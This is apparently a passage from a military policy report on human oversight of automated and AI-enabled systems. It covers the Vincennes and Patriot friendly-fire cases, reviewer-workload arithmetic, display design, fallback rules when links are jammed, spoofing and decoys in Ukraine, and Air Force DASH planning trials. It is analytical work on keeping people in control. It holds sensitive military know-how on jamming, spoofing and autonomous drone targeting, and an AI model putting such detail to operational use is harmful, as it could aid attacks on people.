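Inside the ship's control room, the crew saw the situation differently. They treated any unknown aircraft from Bandar Abbas as a possible enemy, and they had heard that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. An operator reported a military code of the kind Iranian F-14s used. Investigators thought his equipment was still pointing at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules and missed it. The flight had left 27 minutes late, and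 the ship's clocks were not set to Iranian time.

Somebody called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. But other crew members began reporting that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that they misinterpreted Aegis data on its altitude, speed and bearing. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat, when the airliner was about 9 miles away.

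Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once the *Vincennes* crew believed they were facing an F-14, they fitted later information to that belief. The crew of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* were tracking the same aircraft and identified it as non-hostile, but only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

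The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed where an aircraft was but not whether it was climbing. To find out, an operator had to read its altitude on a small screen, remember it, and compare it with the next reading. Later analysts noticed that the system had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

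After the inquiry, the Defense Secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined. The American military was investigating itself, and the published version of its report did not disclose that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, which American officials admitted only years later. That omission affects any judgment of who was to blame for the confrontation, but it has less bearing on what the crew did with the data, because the ship's tapes agree with information from the *Sides*.

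Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry supports the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code correctly, but the crew, who had to interpret this data, misinterpreted it.

### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot air defence system does more of the interpreting. Its computers track an object, classify it as an aircraft or a type of missile, and display the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded query that equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews defended troops and bases against ballistic missiles that could arrive within minutes.

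In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computers classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery's crew. The crew queried the aircraft and received no answer. They had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

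US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed the existing rules, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The British inquiry agreed that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, but also found other causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending aircraft could match it. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computers would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited.

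A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and attacked it. No one was hurt. Then, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the crew to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

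A Defense Science Board panel (2005) reviewed all three incidents. SpaceNews reports that the panel found Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly, and nobody had combined Patriot's data with data from other sensors. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the panel still called the system a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. But Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the panel could not understand why it had never received a robust fix.

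Trusting the icon was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the alarms would have been false. A crew that knew only that the system was 99.99% accurate, and not what share of its alarms were real, would have had far too much confidence in each one.

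### Opposite mistakes

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread largely correct data. A program that detected the airliner's steady climb and alerted the crew might have saved it. The Patriot crews read their screens correctly but trusted a wrong classification, and a better chance to question it might have saved the aircraft. Telling crews to trust their machines more would make the first kind of accident less likely but the second more likely, and telling them to trust machines less would do the reverse.

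The difference in design is easier to act on. A Patriot operator saw a conclusion without much of the evidence for it. On the *Vincennes*, the evidence was available, but the crew had to assemble it during a gunfight. A reviewer needs both the conclusion and the evidence, in a form that takes seconds to compare.

Waiting would have helped in both cases, but the crews could not know that, and a ship that holds fire against a real F-14 may lose its own sailors. Checking with a nearby source that had observed the target separately, such as the *Sides*, would have helped more than another minute with the same screen, if the crews could have reached it in time.

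### The reviewers' arithmetic

Most reviews in a headquarters are less rushed than that, but reviewers can still run out of time if there are too many recommendations. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets in a day, and ten reviewers work 12-hour shifts. Without breaks, they have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each recommendation. If a real check takes 30 minutes, they can check 240 of the 1,000.

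Suppose also that 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer who does a full check catches 70% of errors. The results depend on how the headquarters organises the work:

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Wrong recommendations left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 10 |
| Full check of 240 chosen at random | 10 | 8.3 |
| Full check of the 240 riskiest, which contain half the errors | 10 | 6.5 |
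| Full check of all 1,000 | 42 | 3 |
| Two independent full checks of all 1,000 | 84 | 0.9 |
| Two full checks, where the second relies on the record that misled the first | 84 | up to 3 |

The last two rows cost the same. The second reviewer removes about two more errors only by having a separate way to find them.

Ten reviewers could instead glance at all 1,000, but this beats checking 240 at random only if a glance catches more than about 17% of errors (0.24 × 0.7). A glance may well do that for a smudged picture, but it probably won't for a wrong date in a database.

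If reviewers check 240 at random and the commander postpones the rest, on average fewer than one of the strikes that go ahead will be wrong.

American strikes in the Iran war averaged about 340 a day. Checking each one for 30 minutes would take 170 hours a day, which 15 reviewers could cover in 12-hour shifts. A large military can provide that many reviewers on an average day, so where reviewers have only a minute or two per strike, it is partly because too few were assigned.

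### What to put on the screen

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how any change to the display would affect staffing. With 1,000 recommendations a day, each extra minute per recommendation adds about 17 hours of review a day, or roughly one and a half more reviewers.

Some improvements save time. An arrow beside the airliner's symbol showing that it was climbing would have saved the *Vincennes* crew from comparing altitudes from memory. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, recommended redesigning the displays so that commanders could see vital information in one place.

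Showing the machine's confidence takes a few seconds, and some evidence suggests that it works. In a 2006 experiment, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 pilots an aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who could see its confidence rise and fall had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. The displayed confidence has to reflect how likely the machine is to be right, though. The Patriot's software might have reported high confidence that the Tornado was an anti-radiation missile, because the aircraft matched the broad description of one.

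Reviewers therefore also need the basis for the score, including where each fact behind it came from. They may read this in a minute, but following it up can take the full half hour.

A longer explanation is not necessarily better. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. According to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. A link to the original picture may therefore be more useful than a paragraph-long justification from a language model.

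Software that chooses among several options can also show the ones it rejected. A transport officer who sees only "north road" can either accept it or plan a route from scratch. If the screen adds "south road: two hours longer, lower risk of ambush", the officer can see which trade-off the software has made and may know that the delay no longer matters. The evidence for this remedy is less direct. Philip Smith and colleagues found in 1997 that airline dispatchers and pilots were more likely to accept a poor flight plan if the computer suggested it at the start than if they had to explore routes themselves. This shows the harm of a single early suggestion better than the benefit of listing alternatives. Comparing two or three roads might take a couple of minutes, which is reasonable when routing a convoy but too long when responding to an incoming missile.

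The most demanding remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced their acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, so a staff may try to avoid them. The remedy can also reduce acceptance of correct advice. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022, those who recorded their judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

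If a first judgement takes five minutes, a headquarters that required one for every recommendation would need seven more reviewers. It could instead require one only for irreversible actions and for a random sample of the rest, to keep its staff in practice. On the sampled cases, officers would do the work without the machine and then compare their answers with the machine's. The comparisons would also regularly show the commander whether the officers' skill is fading.

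### Supervising a machine that is already moving

A commander can review a recommendation before acting on it, but a self-driving lorry is already moving, so its supervisor has to notice trouble and step in before it is too late. Coactive design, which the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, starts from how people and machines depend on each other's work. Designers use it to work out what each must be able to see, expect and change.

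A machine is observable if its teammates can tell what it is doing and what it has sensed. It is predictable if they can anticipate what it will do next, and directable if they can change that in time. The same applies in the other direction. For example, a lorry's software must be able to detect whether the transport officer has seen its question.

The designers break a task into small steps. For each step, they list who could do it, how reliably, and who could help. Then they work out what information the helper needs. Suppose a lorry usually recognises a flooded stretch of road but sometimes misclassifies it as wet tarmac. The transport officer can often tell the difference from a picture. So the lorry has to send the picture before it reaches the water (observable), show its planned route (predictable), and stop short if the officer tells it to (directable). If the picture takes 20 seconds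 to arrive and the officer needs 30 seconds to answer, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second must send it at least 500 metres plus its stopping distance before the water. If its cameras have a range of only 200 metres, the lorry must slow down or wait for the answer.

By this standard, the Patriot that shot down Lieutenant White was badly designed for its crew. The crew could see an icon but not why the computer had chosen it. If Scharre's account is right, they also did not expect that making the launchers ready would fire them, and they found out too late to stop it.

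The best-known evidence for coactive design comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which teams used a poor radio link to supervise robots through tasks such as opening doors and climbing stairs. Johnson's institute used the method to prepare, and its team won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the final in 2015. The team also had excellent engineers, so its success cannot show how much the method contributed, and nobody was attacking the robots. The method takes the most effort before the operation, because engineers and soldiers have to work through every step together. During the operation, each update takes some of the supervisor's attention. An officer watching six lorries cannot study six videos, so the lorries should report exceptions. They should also send a regular signal that all is well, so that the officer doesn't mistake a silent lorry for a safe one.

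### Pfaff's test of fit

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, examines people, data, tools and procedures as a whole. Pfaff argues that with AI, commanders and staffs do less work gathering information and more interpreting it and judging what is uncertain. Pfaff also holds that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough to decide whether an AI-enabled system deserves trust, because it works with probabilities and often cannot be inspected. The better test, according to Pfaff, is whether the system fits its environment well enough to produce useful understanding and support sound judgement.

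The framework has three parts, representational, inferential and adaptive fit, and a headquarters could turn each into a practical question. The first is whether the system's picture includes what matters in the current situation. A map that doesn't show refugees does not fit when the road is full of them. The second is whether the system's conclusions follow from the evidence under current conditions. Patriot's rule for recognising a missile may have worked against heavy missile attacks, but it fitted badly when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The third is whether the people and the software change when the situation does. The panel's complaint that nobody had fixed Patriot's known identification problem suggests that its adaptive fit was poor too.

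These questions are useful because a system's good record in one place may be weak evidence of how it will perform in another. But fit is harder to measure than an error rate, and a staff that wants to keep its new system could easily persuade itself that the fit is good. Past performance under similar conditions is still some of the best evidence, and thinking about fit helps a commander decide which conditions count as similar. Discussing the three questions might take half an hour at the start of each day, and would not replace the checks on individual recommendations.

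### Warning signs

An approval rate near 100% may mean that reviewers aren't checking recommendations, but careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when few recommendations are wrong. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.0%, one who catches 70% of the errors approves 99.3%, and one who never looks approves 100%. These rates are hard to tell apart in a normal day's work. Airport security deals with the same problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. A headquarters can similarly insert recommendations it knows to be wrong, as long as it ensures nobody can act on them. If reviewers approve 18 out of 20 of those, their approval of other recommendations is little evidence that those are right.

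Commanders are not the only people who can ask for such figures. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. Other signs that a review has become a formality are:

- Reviewers spend less time on a recommendation than it takes to open the evidence behind it.
- Hard cases take no longer than easy ones.
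- The number of recommendations doubles, but the number of reviewers and the length of the working day stay the same.
- Reviewers give their reasons in the machine's own words.
- The first and second checks both lead back to one database.
- Nobody can say when a reviewer last stopped something, or the last person who did so got into trouble for causing a delay.
- Staff cannot do the task without the software, or have not tried for months.
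- Operators disagree about what the machine will do when they press a button.
- Reviewers go on rejecting good recommendations from a system that has clearly improved.

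## Preparing for lost communications and deception

A transport officer can stop a self-driving lorry only while a signal reaches it. If an enemy jams the link, a lorry programmed to wait for permission is useless until the jamming ends, and one cheap jammer can halt a whole convoy. A lorry programmed to carry on acts on increasingly outdated information, and nobody can update it if a bridge has fallen or the order has changed. The commander has to choose between these dangers in advance, because the lorry can't receive the decision after it loses contact.

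### How jamming changed drone use in Ukraine

Early in the war, pilots steered small attack drones by radio, using video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the radio signal with noise. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes how jammers shrank during 2023 from systems that filled a lorry to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms. Jamming also disrupted satellite-guided weapons. The accuracy of Excalibur artillery shells fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

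CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) cites pilots who said that small, cheap attack drones had a success rate of only 10–15% on most missions. Jamming was one of several causes of failure. Hills blocked signals, targets moved, tired pilots made mistakes, and Ukraine's own jammers interfered with its drones.

One remedy keeps the pilot in control by replacing the radio link with a long optical fibre that trails behind the drone. The fibre gives an enemy no radio signal to jam or detect, but it makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and usually limits its range to 10–25 kilometres. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%.

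The other remedy moves some of the guidance onto the drone. The pilot flies towards the target, picks it out on the video and locks on, and software steers the final approach, where jamming is often worst. CSIS's interviewees said this raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs almost seven drones per success without the software and about 1.3 with it. The success rates are estimates from soldiers and from companies, some of which sell the systems. A success here means that the drone reached the target its pilot chose, even if the pilot chose wrongly.

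By 2026 Ukraine was using similar guidance at longer ranges. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. A defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Neither figure shows how many drones missed or hit the wrong target.

Ground robots are further behind. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Kostiuk and colleagues call reliable communication the central constraint on ground robots. Satellite terminals lose their connection under trees. Training software to drive there is slow and expensive because craters and wreckage keep changing the ground. The brigade's self-driving lorries are therefore more capable than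 most of the robots in Ukraine.

### What developers leave to people

In most of these systems a person still chooses the target. According to CSIS, this is because developers cannot fully predict how an AI model will behave in combat, decoys and bad weather confuse it, and Ukrainian law does not define an autonomous weapon. Kostiuk and colleagues add that the law has no way to hold a machine responsible. Front-line troops are also cautious about swarms. Units using one company's swarm software typically fly three to eight drones together, partly because larger groups overload the radio network.

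There are exceptions, probably more now than when CSIS wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a single test two years earlier, in which ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russian V2U drones examined in Ukraine lacked the equipment an operator would need to control them and appeared to select their own targets.

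The case for letting a system fire without individual approval is stronger in air defence. The Cipher Brief argues that when many drones attack at once, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. Most of the targets have nobody on board, although the Patriot shootings killed the crews of friendly aircraft.

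### Command posts that are harder to find

An enemy can also cut a link by destroying the headquarters. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reported in 2025 that Russian drones were systematically looking for command posts, radars, jammers and drone pilots. The white casings and heat of satellite terminals helped give positions away, so Ukrainian troops began burying and camouflaging the terminals.

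The Ukrainian and Russian armies have both moved headquarters underground. Militarnyi's *225th Regiment Transitions to Underground Command Operations* describes a Ukrainian regiment's new buried command post. UNITED24 Media reports that one Russian brigade has dug kilometres of tunnels under about three metres of cover, and that dispersed underground layouts are replacing single bunkers. The Estonian think tank ICDS recommends dispersing fighting positions too, with networks of posts for three to eight people instead of strongpoints for 30 to 100 or more.

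Dispersal makes a headquarters depend more on its communications. Officers in one bunker can talk across a table, but if they split into five posts, up to ten pairs of posts may need a link. Ukraine has relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine had about 5,000 terminals in spring 2022 and as many as 200,000 by October 2025. They warn about depending on one supplier, and report that Ukrainian forces now plan for interrupted connections by combining satellites with mobile networks, radio relays and software that works locally.

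CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that early in 2026 Starlink disabled thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals that Russian troops were using, at about the time the Kremlin cut off the troops' access to the messaging app Telegram. Headquarters lost contact with forward units. Some newly arrived assault groups, which commanders had been guiding by live video one kilometre at a time, got lost. One lorry carrying most of a platoon drove into advancing Ukrainians, and as many as 15 Russians died.

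When communications fail, soldiers who know only the next kilometre of their route cannot carry on without instructions. CEPA overstates the case for mission command in concluding that it alone is foolproof in these conditions, since Kameke was free to act on his own initiative at Spicheren and still misjudged the French. Better connections were not decisive either, because the Ukrainian counter-attacks recovered less than 0.1% of the country. CEPA also recommends backup links, and notes that some Ukrainian units have put as many as 15 on a single robot.

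A headquarters should also name a successor to each officer who commands its machines. If a missile destroys the transport officer's post, the lorries must be able to accept orders from the successor, who needs the codes and an up-to-date copy of the plan.

### Four fallback rules

A fallback rule sets what a machine does when it loses contact. Most rules are versions of these four:

| Rule | Where it suits | What it risks |
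|---|---|---|
| Return | A scout drone with enough battery and a safe way home | The task fails, one jammer can turn back every convoy, and the enemy may follow the machine to its base |
| Hold | A short interruption, with somewhere to hide | A parked lorry is easier to hit, and a hovering drone runs out of battery |
| Finish the current task | A task that is nearly done and depends on facts that change slowly | The reason for the task may have gone, and nobody can cancel it |
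| Continue within narrower limits | A long interruption and a task worth some risk | The staff may choose the wrong limits, and this rule takes the most work to write and test |

According to CSIS, the pilot of one type of attack drone can already switch on a "cruise control" when the signal weakens, which keeps the drone's height, speed and direction constant until it leaves the jammed area. The portable jammers CSIS describes cover a radius of about 200–300 metres, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cross the widest of these areas in 30 seconds. The rule works because the interruption is short and there is little to hit in the air. It would not suit a lorry, which has to steer around obstacles such as craters.

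An enemy who learns a rule can exploit it. If lorries always hold at the same crossroads when they lose contact, the enemy can jam their communications and then shell the crossroads. Staff should change the holding places between trips and choose the rule to suit the task.

The machine needs a rule for when to treat contact as lost. An uncrewed lorry that reacts to every two-second gap will keep stopping, while one that waits an hour may drive a long way on a cancelled order. When contact returns, the machine should first report where it is and what it has done, and a person should then renew its authority. Old messages may arrive together, so each order needs to show when it was sent and when it expires.

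### A convoy cut off for ten minutes, two hours and a day

In this invented case, the six lorries leave the depot at 18:00 with ammunition for the battalion, 40 kilometres away. They average 10 kilometres an hour in the dark. At 20:00, halfway there, they lose all contact. The last update placed an enemy patrol 30 kilometres from the road. At 20 kilometres an hour, the patrol could reach the road by 21:30, half an hour before the lorries are due at the battalion. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each hour that something else about the route changes, such as a new minefield or a different plan for friendly artillery.

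| Time without contact | What may have changed | What the lorries may do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (20:10) | The patrol could have moved about 3 kilometres. There is a 1% chance that the route has changed. | Follow the planned road, and choose tracks round obstacles inside the approved corridor |
| 2 hours (22:00) | The patrol could have been on the road for half an hour. The chance of another change is 10%. | Stay hidden off the road, try to make contact at set times, and move only to escape immediate danger such as fire |
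| A day (20:00 the next day) | The patrol could be anywhere, and the battalion may have moved. The chance of another change is 71%. | Stay where they are until somebody brings a new order |

The lorries' authority narrows in steps between the first two rows. From 20:30 they may use only the planned road and must stop if something blocks it. At 21:00 they head for the next hiding place. The staff have picked hiding places every 5 kilometres, so the lorries should be off the road by 21:30.

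If the link fails, the armed drone escorting them must not attack anyone new, because its operator picks every target. It can keep filming until its battery runs low, and should then land away from its crew so that it doesn't lead the enemy to them.

Information about the road home ages as fast as information about the road ahead, so a convoy that is going to turn back should do so early. After a day, turning back is about as uncertain as continuing.

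The brigade can also use the rules to decide where to look. At 22:00 it has heard nothing for two hours, but its staff can work out that the lorries are hidden 30 to 35 kilometres along the route, unless something stopped them earlier. The brigade can keep its artillery away from that stretch and send a courier, or a drone with a short-range radio. If the lorries' only instruction had been to use their best judgement, the brigade might have to search the whole corridor.

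These times suit a load that can wait. If the battalion will run out of ammunition at 23:00, hiding the lorries could do more harm than risking them. The commander could decide before departure to have two lorries drive on after 21:00 while the other four hide. The enemy might capture those two loads, but the battalion would have a chance of receiving some ammunition in time.

### Camouflage, decoys and false data

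A jammed machine can detect that it has lost contact. Deception is more dangerous in this respect because the machine's sensors and links still seem to be working. Camouflage hides something real, a decoy imitates something that isn't there, and false data corrupts what the machine receives.

Spoofing is a common way to feed a machine false data: a transmitter imitates navigation satellites so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. Kostiuk and colleagues report that better Russian antennas have made ordinary jamming of satellite navigation largely ineffective, which pushes forces towards spoofing and corrupted data. A spoofed lorry could leave its corridor and enter a minefield while its software places it in the middle of the road. One way to protect the lorry is to have it compare its satellite position with the distance measured by its wheels and with what its cameras see, and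 stop if they disagree. By 2025 nearly all new Ukrainian drones had some defence of this kind. An enemy who captures a radio might also send false orders, so the lorries need a way to verify who sent each one.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as snow. The software has changed a great deal since then, so those figures are out of date. No newer public comparison seems to exist, so a commander who relies on Maven should ask for current results in the weather and terrain the force expects. Average accuracy also may not reflect how the system performs against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

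CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage confuse both people and algorithms, but that software can pick up small differences people miss. This advantage may not last, because the enemy can change the decoys. Ukrainian engineers therefore keep retraining their models on new footage from the front.

Even with good detection software, a force can waste most of its attacks if decoys are cheap. Suppose an enemy has 10 real missile launchers and 30 decoys, and the software flags 9 of the real ones and half of the decoys. Only 9 of its 24 detections are real, or about 38%. If the enemy doubles the number of decoys, the share falls to 23%, although the software is no worse than before. A second sensor helps if it measures something else, such as whether an engine has been running, but the enemy can respond by putting heaters in the decoys. Wasted attacks are harder to notice when they are made with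 one-way drones, because the drone's camera is destroyed along with the target. Unless another drone is watching, the attackers may never learn that they hit a decoy.

The brigade can deceive the enemy's machines too. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the War in Ukraine*, based partly on a visit in October 2025, notes that Ukraine has invested in decoys and deception. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) say better deception is one of the first uses of human-machine teams that Britain and the United States should develop. The brigade's own staff need to know which convoys are fake, or they may send troops to protect empty lorries.

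### Whether autonomy solves the communications problem

There is good evidence that AI guidance can steer a drone through its final approach despite jamming. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said his unit could not have hit one target 20 kilometres away without it. Trench Art, an online publication about the war in Ukraine, judges that such guidance has largely solved the jamming problem for Ukraine's drones. RSIS argues that it makes drones immune to jamming and removes the need for a link to the operator. But a drone without a link cannot receive news that friendly troops have reached the target first or that a ceasefire has begun.

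The main objection to autonomy is that it moves the uncertainty to the machine's judgement. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza (2026) and The Insider summarise a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined wreckage. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was supposed to pick the final target by itself. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there. The Insider calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a drone of this kind.

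If that account is right, the software failed at steering, not at recognising the tanks. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where even a perfect hit could have killed bystanders. The strike is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when nobody can call off an attack than of how often machines misidentify targets.

The longer a drone flies after the last human decision, the older the information behind its strike. If a pilot locks on from a kilometre away and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the pilot's information is 50 seconds old when the drone hits. If a drone flies for an hour without contact and then selects a target, the operator's information is an hour old, and software alone has decided what the target is. The claim that autonomy solves the problem of lost communications is strong in the first case and weak in the second.

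Moving uncertainty to a machine does not necessarily increase it, though, because a pilot watching poor video delayed by two or three seconds also makes mistakes. Neither army publishes error rates that would allow a fair comparison. Until one does, limiting where a drone operates can reduce the harm from recognition errors, since an empty stretch of front has fewer civilians to mistake for soldiers than a city. Kaushal and colleagues point out that taking a person out of one step moves the boundary between people and machines but does not end the need for teamwork. A sensible boundary for the brigade's armed drone would let the software finish an attack that its operator has just begun, but not start one while the drone is cut off from its operator.

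## Testing a human-machine team before relying on it

Authority limits and fallback rules set out what people and machines should do together. To find out whether they can do it, a commander has to test them together, including when something goes wrong. The US Air Force has run one of the best-documented series of such tests. Since April 2025, it has held two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers write planning tools on the spot, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a battle, then use the tools in a simulated war.

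### The 2025 rounds

The Air Force divides battle planning into steps, and each round in 2025 tested one of them.

| Round | Task | Participants | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions towards an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply, are possible, permitted and desirable | Four company teams and one military team of programmers; US and Canadian battle managers | Crews without the tools, then with them | Decisions seven times faster and three times as many valid answers, with machine errors "on par" with human ones |
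| DASH 2, summer | Choose the best aircraft and weapon for a target | Six company teams and one military team; Air Force battle managers | Crews without the tools against crews with them | 10 options in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes; some of the machine's were not viable |
| DASH 3, September | Build a whole course of action, including support such as refuelling and jamming | Six company teams and one military team; US, Canadian and British operators | People's plans against the tools' plans | Best tool 97% viable, with plans in under a minute; people 48% viable, in about 19 minutes |

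Most of the public figures come from the organisers. Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing whose squadron hosts the series, describes the first round in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). In that round, crews first fought a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. By the second run, they knew the simulator and the kind of problem to expect, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed, but it could easily hide a small rise in errors.

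### Two accounts of DASH 2

The Department of War's enthusiastic account of the second round, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was as accurate as people and generated 30 times more options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Days later, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, gave reporters a less positive assessment. He said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). For example, he said, the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor even though the weather was cloudy (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build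 in proper checks.

Both accounts can be true. A machine can be "on par" with people and still make mistakes, because people make them too. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. If the people in the trial also got 70% right, their three options would include about one bad one, while the machine's ten would include three. At the same error rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and even if 90% were valid, 600 would be bad. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 would need 50 hours to check an hour's output. The software can show only its highest-ranked options, but then the ranking has to be right.

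An average can also hide errors that occur together. A tool that ignores cloud may do very well on clear days, then recommend the wrong weapon for one target after another on cloudy ones. Two crews that make the same number of mistakes for unrelated reasons are less dangerous, because one may notice what the other missed.

The dispute would be easier to settle if the Air Force published error rates for the people, for each tool, and for people and tool together. The phrase "on par" gives none of these. General Claude's account is the more useful of the two for anyone planning another test, because it describes faults to test for.

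### What 97% against 48% means

The third round produced the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes it as a dramatic improvement in speed and quality. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The organisers had deliberately taken people out of their usual work. Besides planning airstrikes, participants had an hour to work out how to protect a drifting navy ship and gather intelligence on a strange radio signal. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They used unclassified imitations of their normal networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot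 parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Nobody gave the humans similar help, for instance a one-page summary or a day to rehearse.

The comparison also sets the best machine against typical people. Choosing the winner after the test makes it look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each get 85% of their plans right in the long run, and each submits 30 plans, there is a 29% chance that at least one will score 97% or more by luck. The official account does not give the number of plans behind either percentage, so readers cannot work out how much luck was involved. But if there were about 30 plans, luck cannot explain the whole gap, because a tool that gets 48% of its plans right in the long run would almost never score 97%.

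Comparing the best tool with an ordinary crew makes some sense, because the Air Force would buy the best tool and give it to ordinary crews. For a fair comparison, the Air Force should first pick the best tool and then retest it on new problems.

"Viable" also had a narrow meaning. Assessors judged the plans in a simulation, where the briefing supplied the odds that each missile or jammer would work. A plan that fits those odds may fail if they are wrong. Henley does not say who the assessors were, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

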